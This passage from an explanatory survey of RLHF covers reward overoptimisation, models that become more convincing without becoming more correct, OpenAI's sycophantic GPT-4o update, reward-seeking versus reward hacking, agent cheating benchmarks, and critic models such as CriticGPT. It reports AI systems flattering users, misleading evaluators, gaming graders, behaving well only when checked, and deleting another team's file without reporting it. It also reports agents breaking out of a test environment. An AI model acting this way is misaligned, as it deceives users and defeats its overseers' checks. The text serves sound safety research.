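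Limozin and colleagues found that many of these comparisons were unfair because software errors had weakened the SFT models used as baselines. To save memory, training software splits each batch into smaller pieces and adds up their gradients before updating the model. Since September 2024, a bug in DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, had discarded every piece except the first in certain configurations. A smaller error in another package averaged the loss within each piece and then averaged the results, which gave too much weight to tokens in pieces with less text. Fixing both errors raised an SFT model's average score from 48.3% to 54.0%. The problem with SRFT's baseline was its learning rate, which was ten times lower than the one the other methods used.

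With these faults corrected, training in sequence scored higher on maths than the mixed methods. The table shows average scores, including the best result reported for any of five mixed methods.

| Model and tests | SFT only | SFT, then reinforcement learning | Best mixed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, six maths tests | 52.2 | 57.0 | 53.2 (SRFT) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, three tests of science and general knowledge | 52.4 | 59.9 | 62.5 (SRFT) |
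| Llama-3.1-8B, five maths tests | 33.9 | 43.7 | 21.5 (HPT) |

With only 50 steps of reinforcement learning, the sequence still beat all five mixed methods on maths, and it used about half as much computation as LUFFY, one of the five.

The result is strong evidence against the published claims, but it doesn't rule out a benefit from mixing. SRFT kept its lead outside maths, and Limozin and colleagues reran only two of the five methods themselves. All five methods also started from a pretrained model, so a mixed stage might still help a policy that has already been through proper SFT.

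In October 2026, Song, Zhang and colleagues revived the case for mixing on a larger scale in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*. They derive reinforcement learning as a form of maximum-likelihood training, in which the model learns to predict text from a target distribution that its own scored answers help define. Pretraining, SFT and reinforcement learning then share one loss and differ only in their data. The usual sequence is one of many possible schedules, and the developer decides how much of each kind of data to use and when. In their experiments, a system that mixed fixed data with the model's own answers was more accurate for the same amount of computation, solved a wider range of tasks and preserved more of the model's other abilities.

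## What goes wrong when the learned reward is optimised too hard

Reinforcement learning trains the policy to get higher scores from the reward model. The policy's answers usually improve at first, but later they stop improving or get worse while the score keeps rising. Researchers call this **overoptimisation**.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) distinguishes three quantities: how good a response is, how people rate it, and what reward it earns in training. Training can go wrong because the reward model mispredicts people's ratings or because those ratings are themselves mistaken. A policy can also learn to pursue high scores from whatever grades its work, rather than to do the task well. This can happen even when every score is accurate, because a policy trying to please an accurate grader behaves the same as one trying to do the task well.

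| Failure | Example with the bedtime story | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model mispredicts the evaluator | The reward model gives its top score to a story full of exclamation marks, which a labeller would reject | Stopping earlier, more comparisons, fresh comparisons of the current policy's answers |
| The evaluator misjudges the response | The labeller approves a story that confidently gives the wrong landing date | More time, expert evaluators, checks against known answers, assisted evaluation |
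| The policy aims at the grader | The policy gets the date right only when it expects somebody to check | Graders that are harder to fool, tests of what the policy does when its grader and its users want different things |

More comparisons from the same labellers wouldn't correct the wrong landing date, because the reward model would only learn their mistake more precisely.

### Measuring overoptimisation with a simulated judge

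Finding where true quality peaks requires reliable human ratings at many points during training, which is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human raters with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its score as the true reward. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of the labels. Finally, they optimised a policy against one of the smaller models and tracked the large model's score.

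Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gain in true reward followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The coefficient α sets how quickly the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimisation then lowers it. The table uses the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n. The number of samples comes from the earlier formula for best-of-n's KL divergence.

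| d | KL divergence (nats) | Samples per question | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2 and falls to zero at d = α/β = 4. With these values, a developer who used 16 samples would still be on the rising part of the curve, and nobody would draw the 24 million samples needed to wipe out the gain.

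Reinforcement learning can move the policy much further. Under its formula, the true reward peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1). Again using invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true reward peaks at 1.36 when d ≈ 2.7 and is back to zero at d ≈ 7.4. Gao and colleagues warn that this formula probably fails for very small d, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

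However, KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence to achieve the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. A safe divergence for best-of-n is therefore little help in choosing a safe one for reinforcement learning. When Gao and colleagues plotted true reward against the small model's score instead of against KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true reward.

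### Why the true reward falls

Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. Suppose the learned score equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. Selecting high-scoring responses then partly selects for lucky noise:

expected gain in true reward = gain in score · Var(reward) / ( Var(reward) + Var(noise) )

If the two variances are equal, a response that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better than average. Optimising harder still improves the responses, but by half as much as the score indicates.

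The true reward falls only if the relationship between score and quality changes as the policy moves. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were better throughout the training comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better. The policy then writes answers longer than any the judge compared, and the extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the β term to this kind of error.

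Larger reward models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Training four times on the same comparisons gave no improvement, but using four times as many comparisons helped substantially. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion, so it gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence.

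The KL penalty acted like stopping training early, because the true reward at a given KL divergence was the same with or without it. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examined methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences as the measure of true quality. The formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

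### How far more comparisons help

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one by treating the problem as a choice among responses whose true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the policy learns from M comparisons and stays within K nats of the reference model, its average gain can be at most

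σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where p is the chance that a given response is relevant to a new prompt. The K in this formula reflects how selective a policy can be without moving far. The other term reflects how many responses the comparisons cover. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, the policy knows nothing about the rest, and the best of many random draws improves only slowly as the number of draws grows.

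The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Too small a K wastes some of the comparisons, while too large a K allows extra movement that can only exploit errors. K should therefore grow in step with the logarithm of M, so doubling the data justifies moving about 0.7 nats further.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For their smallest reward model, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best achievable gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Plain ln M explained 99.0%, so this case shows that returns diminish sharply but doesn't establish the exact form. With larger reward models and noise-free labels, √(ln M) fitted significantly better. Increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises √(ln M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

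These experiments selected or reweighted responses already sampled and did not train a policy. The theory also assumes that developers choose which responses to compare without knowing which are good. It therefore leaves out the most direct remedy, comparing the policy's current answers.

### Fresh comparisons and their cost

A reward model becomes less accurate as the policy moves away from the responses that people compared. Developers can pause training, sample new answers from the current policy, have people compare them and retrain the reward model. If the policy has started to overuse exclamation marks, labellers will see many of them in the new answers and prefer the answers with fewer, and the retrained reward model will give those answers higher scores.

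Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If the policy covers a total distance d in k rounds of equal length, with a new reward model each time, the gain in true reward is

R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round out to d = 7.4 left no gain. Splitting the same distance into two rounds would give a gain of 2.6, and splitting it into four would give 5.1. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption, and they expect the formula to break down when rounds are very short.

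Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same benefit but doubles the labelling. If a round needs 2,000 comparisons and each takes five minutes, labelling takes about 170 person-hours per round, or about 1,300 for eight rounds. Training must either wait for the new labels or continue against the old reward model. In the formula, new rounds also don't reduce the losses from random noise, which lower α.

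New comparisons can't be more reliable than the people who make them. These people may judge less accurately as the policy gets better at producing answers they like.

### Answers that became more convincing but not more correct

Wen and colleagues tested whether ordinary RLHF has this effect, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the second, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of its tests (34 on average).

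The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on demonstrations, then with PPO. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from different models. For the programming task, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. A pilot study showed that people mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. This reward correlated with people's verdicts almost as closely (0.59) as the verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

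Thirty-five experienced readers evaluated answers to questions, with three minutes for each question. Ten students who knew Python evaluated programs, with ten minutes for each program, and could run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know which model had produced an answer. The table shows how reinforcement learning affected their judgments.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong answers approved |
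|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely changed. In the first row, evaluators choosing between two answers ended up doing worse than chance. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so it measures how convincing the wrong answers were. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become careless.

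Before reinforcement learning, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards they were consistent and sometimes included invented statistics. The trained model's programs were also harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. In one case, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, while the earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests.

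Wen and colleagues also trained models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the imperfect reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

A detector trained on the RLHF model's internal activations to catch wrong programs did little better than guessing. A similar detector had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

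The time limits probably made the evaluators easier to mislead, and the models were small by current standards. But commercial comparison data often comes from quick judgments too. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* later showed that reward models also tend to favour replies that agree with the user. By 2025 the same tendency had caused problems in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

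### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. On 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt to reduce this behaviour, and the next day it began restoring the previous version.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. After supervised fine-tuning, OpenAI trained its models with several reward signals. These measured whether an answer was correct, helpful and safe, whether it followed the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users liked it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and introduced more recent data. Each change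 looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy under control.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The main signal scores an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while user feedback scores them 0.2 and 0.9. If feedback has a weight of 30%, the honest reply earns 0.7 · 1.0 + 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.76 and the flattering one earns 0.69. At 40%, the honest reply earns 0.68 and the flattering one 0.72. Reinforcement learning now favours flattery, although the main signal's scores haven't changed and it still has more weight than the feedback.

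The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, including those of behaviour. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users, whose ratings and usage suggested they liked it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the testers didn't name it as the problem, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

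The user trial was unlikely to reveal the fault because it measured much the same thing as the new reward, which was whether people liked the answers at the time. Fresh feedback on the new model would have had the same bias. OpenAI presented its explanation as an early assessment, so it is uncertain how much the thumbs data contributed compared with the other changes.

OpenAI responded by changing its own evaluation of the model. It added sycophancy tests to the release process and committed to blocking a release over behavioural problems, even when user ratings look good.

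### Policies that aim at the grader

**Reward-seeking** means that a model chooses its behaviour using a representation of what its grader rewards. GPT-4o could have become sycophantic without representing a grader, simply because training reinforced agreeable answers.

Reward-seeking differs from **reward hacking**, which means earning a high score through a flaw in the scoring. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of a model that has learned to mark difficult software tests as "skip". This model is hacking the reward, but it may do so out of habit, without reasoning about how it will be graded. A reward-seeking model, however, may never cheat if it expects its grader to reward honest work.

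Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and at Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, designed a test for reward-seeking. They fine-tune a model on invented articles and textbooks that describe, for example, a grader that rewards one way of writing a loop in Python and users who prefer another. A second copy of the model trains on documents with the preferences swapped. If f is one of the two styles, the result is

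grader gap = rate of f when the grader prefers f − rate of f when the grader prefers the alternative

In both cases, the users prefer the opposite of what the grader prefers. Suppose the first copy uses style f in 70% of programs and the second uses it in 30%. The gap is then 40 percentage points in the direction the grader prefers. A model that followed its users' preferences would have a negative gap. If the documents had only made f more familiar, both copies would use it more often and the gap would stay at zero.

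The researchers applied this test to versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different stages of a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on. When the documents set other parties against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed close to zero.

Similarly, what the model had learned about its grader made little difference to the early version's honesty but a large difference to the late version's. In one test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it couldn't finish the task without the tool. In another, it faced negative consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator. A late version also gave an even number when a user asked for a random odd one, because a stray block of text indicated that a grader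 would reward even numbers.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known tendencies. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had a gap of 33 points on one coding style, and a version trained to hack rewards had a gap of 86. Another open model, Kimi K2.5, changed much less after similar training, which matched its developers' impression that it had learned to hack less strongly. The researchers also trained three models to please users, graders and OpenAI's leadership respectively, and the test identified the right party each time on short programming tasks.

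Not every kind of reinforcement learning produces reward-seeking. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after training with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in many ways, so this doesn't show which part of o3's training was responsible.

### Why reward-seeking might spread

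One explanation is that a wide variety of tasks favours working out what the grader wants over learning tricks specific to one kind of task. In 10,000 training episodes, a trick that works on only one kind of task gets about 1,000 chances to be reinforced if there are 10 kinds, but only about 10 if there are 1,000 kinds. Working out what the grader wants can be reinforced in all 10,000 episodes in either case.

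The essay *Physics of RL* uses a mathematical toy model and finds that enough variety in training can make reward-seeking dominant, even if it is very rare at the start. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The researchers argue that these measurements can be used to test and compare explanations of how traits spread, most of which are still qualitative.

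A reward-seeking policy earns more reward than an honest one on tasks where the grader is wrong. The variety of tasks alone doesn't explain this advantage, because doing what the user intended also works across many tasks. On this view, better graders should reduce the pressure towards reward-seeking as well as the immediate damage from bad scores.

Imitation can also spread cheating. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that fine-tuning a model on reward hacks that did little harm raised its rate of successful hacking on tasks where hacking caused serious harm from 28% to 78%. Training only on tasks without oversight also raised the rate of hacks that required evading oversight, from 23% to 50%. All the tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, which may have made it easier for the behaviour to carry over. Still, developers who train on another model's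 output have reason to filter out examples of cheating.

### What low cheating rates leave open

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan published a comparison of how often models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test, which uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and didn't report it.

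Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports a visible cheating rate of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These large differences between current models suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce visible cheating.

The published rate is an average over the 25 scenarios, so it can be low even if a model does badly on one of them. A model that cheated in a fifth of its runs on one scenario and never on the others would score 0.8%.

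Cheating is also hard to detect. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, points out that researchers usually rely on people or language models to spot it, and both can miss it. Efroni instead plants known loopholes in programming tasks, so that software can tell when an agent uses one. This gives a reliable count of how often agents use those loopholes, but they may still find others.

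Even a perfectly measured cheating rate of 0% would not rule out reward-seeking, because a reward-seeking model has a reason to behave well whenever it expects its grader to penalise cheating, and in a test of cheating that expectation would be correct. A model that is honest everywhere and a model that is honest only when it thinks somebody is checking would both score 0% if they recognised the test. Højmark and colleagues' method can tell such models apart because it changes what a model believes its grader will reward. Gray Swan's test measures how often a model cheats under the test's conditions, but doesn't reveal the reason for its behaviour.

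In a September 2026 revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers an earlier model than the one Gray Swan tested, OpenAI similarly says that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It advises readers to consider how often the model recognises tests and what monitoring can miss. Two months earlier, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation.

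Penalising a reward-seeking model for cheating may not change its motives either. Højmark and colleagues warn that the model may just update its beliefs about what its grader rewards and remain as ready as before to act on them. They recommend testing versions of a model throughout training, before it always behaves well when observed. These tests also need to cover motivations other than reward, because Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several related ones are at least as plausible as wanting a high reward on the current task, and that they carry different risks.

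Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* tentatively proposes a fallback for cases where developers can't prevent reward-seeking. Developers would deliberately give a model a harmless form of reward-seeking, so that flawed training strengthens this form instead of something more dangerous, such as a desire for long-term power. This would not correct the errors in the reward model or in people's judgments, but would only limit what a policy learns from them.

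## Helping evaluators with task decomposition and written critiques

When an evaluator approves a wrong answer, collecting more comparisons from the same evaluator won't correct the reward model. To help evaluators judge better, developers have mainly either split a large task into parts that a person can judge or trained a **critic**, a model that writes comments pointing out flaws in a response.

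### Checking a flaw and finding one

A labeller judging the 300-page history of the Apollo programme might have to read the whole manuscript with reference works open to find one wrong date. If a critic writes that the date of Apollo 11's return on page 212 contradicts the one on page 40, the labeller can check this in a couple of minutes. Assistance relies on it being easier to check a flaw that somebody has pointed out than to find it.

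Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) point out in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that the assumption sometimes fails. A criticism of a plan to stop climate change may depend on a claim about economics, and checking that claim may require a forecast of the plan's effects, which is about as hard as the original question. On matters of taste, labellers may disagree about whether something is a flaw. A model may also be unable to put a flaw into words. If a labeller can't tell a false criticism of a good answer from a true criticism of a bad one, critiques can make their judgment worse.

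### Where the help enters the pipeline

Labellers usually get help just before they record a comparison. They read a critique of each response before choosing the better one, and the rest of the pipeline stays the same. Quotations from sources can help in the same way.

A critique can also lead to a better demonstration. Saunders and colleagues asked labellers to criticise a model's answer and then rewrite it to fix the problem. The rewritten answer can serve as a demonstration for supervised fine-tuning, so the labeller doesn't have to write one from scratch. The researchers collected more than 14,000 rewriting examples for training.

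"Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators" also tested whether models could revise their own answers. The largest models improved their answers when they worked from the best of eight critiques. But writing eight revisions without any critique and keeping the best seemed to work at least as well, so it isn't clear that the critiques were necessary.

### Judging a summary of an unread book

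Wu, Ouyang and colleagues tested decomposition on novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021). Their labellers needed more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarise it, so collecting thousands of judgments of whole-book summaries would have been far too expensive.

A program splits the book into short passages, and the model summarises each one. The program then joins neighbouring summaries into a new text, which the model also summarises. The process repeats until one summary is left.

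| Level | What the model summarises | Summaries for a typical book |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 600 tokens of the book | 200 |
| 1 | 10 to 13 summaries from level 0 | 20 |
| 2 | Up to 8 summaries from level 1 | A few |
| 3 | The summaries from level 2 | 1 |

The model also receives summaries of the preceding parts as context. The task is nearly the same at every level, so one model can do all of it.

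The researchers trained GPT-3 models with the usual pipeline of demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning. To judge a summary at level 1 or above, a labeller read only the shorter summaries that the model had worked from. Reading and summarising a whole book took more than 50 times as long as one of these tasks.

The experiment also directly compared imitation and reward modelling with the same labellers. On single passages, a model trained on 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons did better than one trained on 20,000 demonstrations, and each comparison took about a third as long to collect as each demonstration. With half as much data, the two approaches did about equally well.

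For the final test, Wu and colleagues chose 40 popular books published in 2020, after their model's training data ended. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. More than 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6 and more than 15% received a 5. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too, but the model's were much worse on average and often read like lists of events. People could therefore train a model to summarise books they had not read, but measuring how well this had worked still required labellers to read the books.

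### How errors pass upwards

Whole-book summaries received lower ratings than any single step. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, a man asks the main character for her hand. The wider chapter makes clear that he is asking her to dance, but the model had only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A labeller judges the next summary up against the summaries below it, not against the novel, so a summary that repeats the false proposal counts as accurate, and one that leaves it out might even lose marks.

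Even if only 2% of passage summaries contained a serious false statement, such as an invented figure, a book with 200 passages would have four such summaries on average, and only about one book in 57 would have none. Later summaries leave out most details, which removes some errors but can also remove details that matter. A clue in a mystery may look trivial until the last chapter. Resentment between two characters may build up through moments that are each too small to include in a chapter summary.

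Leike and colleagues had left open whether errors grow or die out along a chain of assistants, and here they grew. Training on the upper levels didn't fix the problem. A model trained only on the first part of each book's tree did about as well as one trained on the whole tree, and the last large model trained on whole trees was worse than the one before it. Wu and colleagues didn't find the cause, but noticed that labellers agreed less with one another when the summaries they worked from were incoherent.

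The researchers wanted labellers to check the original text whenever a summary looked confusing, but the setup was too complicated and their models could read only 2,048 tokens at a time. Models can now read a whole novel at once, which should prevent mistakes like the false proposal. But the labeller still hasn't read the novel and needs some way to check what the model wrote.

### Critics trained by imitation

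Saunders and colleagues, also at OpenAI, worked on a task small enough to check. Their model summarised one aspect of a short text, such as a story's setting. In one case it wrote that a story took place in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the kingdom was in a video game.

The researchers collected the training data in rounds. Labellers first wrote questions and answers, then criticised a model's answers, and finally judged whether model-written critiques were helpful. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning, with no reinforcement learning, to train a single model to write answers, estimate the probability that an answer had a flaw, write critiques and score how helpful a critique was.

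In the main experiment, labellers listed every flaw they could find in a summary. Some also received up to eight critiques from the model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. With this help, labellers found about 50% more flaws. They edited only 15% of the critiques they adopted. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but labellers also found more major and critical ones. They found a flaw in 78% of model-written summaries with help and 54% without, and their average rating of these summaries fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 with help.

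These figures could partly reflect labellers accepting bad criticisms. To check this, Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to spot, and record the flaw. The same people later judged whether other labellers had found it and whether any other criticisms they made were valid.

| Misleading summaries | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Labellers found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
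| Valid criticisms per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of criticisms that were valid | 73% | 71% |

This is stronger evidence than the first result because somebody had recorded the right answer in advance. Even with help, the labellers missed the planted flaw more than half the time.

In an earlier trial, labellers took 6.3 minutes per summary whether they saw eight critiques or none. With the critiques, they found 1.31 flaws per summary instead of 0.74, so the time per flaw fell from about 8.5 minutes to 4.8.

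Reward models are trained on comparisons, and the evidence that critiques help with these was weaker. Saunders and colleagues also tested whether critiques helped a single labeller choose the better of two answers, treating the combined judgment of five unaided labellers as correct. Critiques written by people improved accuracy, but the gain from model-written critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. The test may underrate good critics, because if all five labellers missed a flaw, a labeller who noticed it with a critic's help would be marked wrong.

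### Flaws a model can detect but not explain

A model might correctly estimate that an answer is bad but fail to explain why. Saunders and colleagues measured this by having a model write two answers to the same question and comparing two methods of choosing between them. In the first, they kept the answer that the model rated as less likely to have a flaw. In the second, the model criticised both answers, a person rated how serious each valid criticism was, and the researchers kept the answer whose criticism was less serious. If the first method picks better answers, the model's estimate contains information missing from its critiques.

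On summaries, the first method picked better answers than the critiques did, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. The first method also did better on a type of logic puzzle. The critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions, perhaps because the program that checked the critiques had access to the correct answers.

The gap on summaries matters because a critic can only help a labeller with flaws that it can describe. A policy trained on assisted judgments could keep making mistakes that the critic detects but doesn't describe. But Saunders and colleagues suggest another possible explanation for the gap. The model might recognise the style of a labeller who tends to write poor answers, and mark an answer down without having found a specific flaw in it.

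Two years later, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, found a gap in the other direction. They trained some models to classify programs as sound or faulty and others to write critiques. In the 10% of cases where the best classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics caught the bug about 54% of the time. A classifier's judgment is therefore an unreliable measure of all the problems a model could point out.

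### CriticGPT and its planted bugs

McAleese and colleagues' critic, CriticGPT, came from the same family as GPT-4 and mainly reviewed programs written by ChatGPT. One task was to write a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's program checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that this would also let a user open files in a folder whose name started the same way, such as "/safedir_private".

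To train such a critic, the researchers needed people to judge critiques, which is difficult if those people don't know what is wrong with the program. They solved this by having contractors plant the bugs:

1. A contractor edits a program by ChatGPT to add a subtle bug, and describes the bug as if they had found it in a review. They check that an existing critic misses it in at least one of three attempts.
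2. The contractor compares three model-written critiques with their own description of the bug. They rate whether each critique found the bug, missed other serious problems, invented problems or raised trivial ones, and how good it was overall.
3. A reward model learns to predict the overall rankings.
4. PPO trains the critic to earn a high score from the reward model.

A final search controls how many problems the critic reports. The critic writes a few comments at a time, and the reward model selects the most promising drafts to continue. From 28 drafts, the search keeps the one with the highest value of

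score + λ · (number of passages criticised)

Suppose one draft makes two criticisms and scores 1.5, and another makes five and scores 0.9. If each criticism adds λ to the score, the shorter draft has the higher total when λ = 0.1 (1.7 to 1.4), and the longer one does when λ = 0.3 (2.4 to 2.1). Developers can therefore make the critic more cautious or more thorough by changing λ, without retraining it.

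CriticGPT was trained with the same pipeline it was meant to improve, so it can fail in the same ways. If contractors can't check an obscure criticism, they may reward a made-up one that sounds confident, and training will then produce more of them. The planted bugs reduce this risk because the contractor knows at least one real flaw. Contractors agreed much more about which critique was better when they had a description of the bug, and critics trained without planted bugs did far worse. However, CriticGPT learned to skip kinds of error that contractors seldom planted.

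### What CriticGPT found

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. On bugs that ChatGPT had made, other contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique to the human one 63% of the time. A person had already caught each of these bugs, so they were easier than average. On planted bugs, which were harder, contractors preferred the model's critiques more than 80% of the time. The human reviews were shorter, and the reviewers sometimes didn't know the relevant software library.

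They also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data, mostly from non-programming tasks, that one contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, a second contractor read the answer along with the critique, and in 24% of cases said that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When second contractors rated "flawless" answers without a critique, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The critic had selected the answers in the first group, so the difference reflects how well it picks out suspicious answers as well as how much it helps contractors judge them. Some contractors may also have believed a false criticism.

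In another test, contractors wrote their own reviews starting from CriticGPT's comments. They often deleted comments and less often added new ones. Their reviews covered serious problems much better than reviews by people working alone, but no better than CriticGPT's. The contractors removed some of its invented and trivial criticisms, and for a given number of false alarms, a person working with CriticGPT found more problems than any version of the critic did alone. However, readers didn't prefer the joint reviews to CriticGPT's. They preferred the joint reviews to purely human ones 60% of the time, slightly less often than they had preferred CriticGPT's.

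An experiment in the paper's appendix tested something closer to the judgment that a reward model learns from. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs solved a hard competition problem, and they couldn't run the code. Critiques from an early version of the critic made no significant difference. The researchers suspect the setup was uneven, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce one correct program, while the critic had only one attempt at each critique.

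Neither Saunders and colleagues nor McAleese and colleagues trained a policy on assisted comparisons to see whether it improved. McAleese and colleagues assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data, but warned that a critic could introduce a consistent bias.

### False alarms

In its review of the "/safedir" program, CriticGPT also criticised the function for opening files only for reading, although nobody had asked for anything else. Model critics tend to find something to criticise whenever a user asks them to. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) tested five models on claims that each contained a known flaw. A researcher checked a sample of 100 reviews by hand. All 100 reported a problem, with 44 identifying the known flaw and 56 raising some other concern.

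A false alarm can also distract from a real bug. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes small experiments with one planted bug in each of five Python functions. Detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and how much specialist knowledge the bug required. All five reviews of one function that used the wrong interpolation method raised a doubt about sorting instead and declared the program correct.

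OpenAI's later work on code review gives a formula for when a comment is worth showing. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, want reviewers to maximise

P(correct) · C_saved − C_verify − P(incorrect) · C_false

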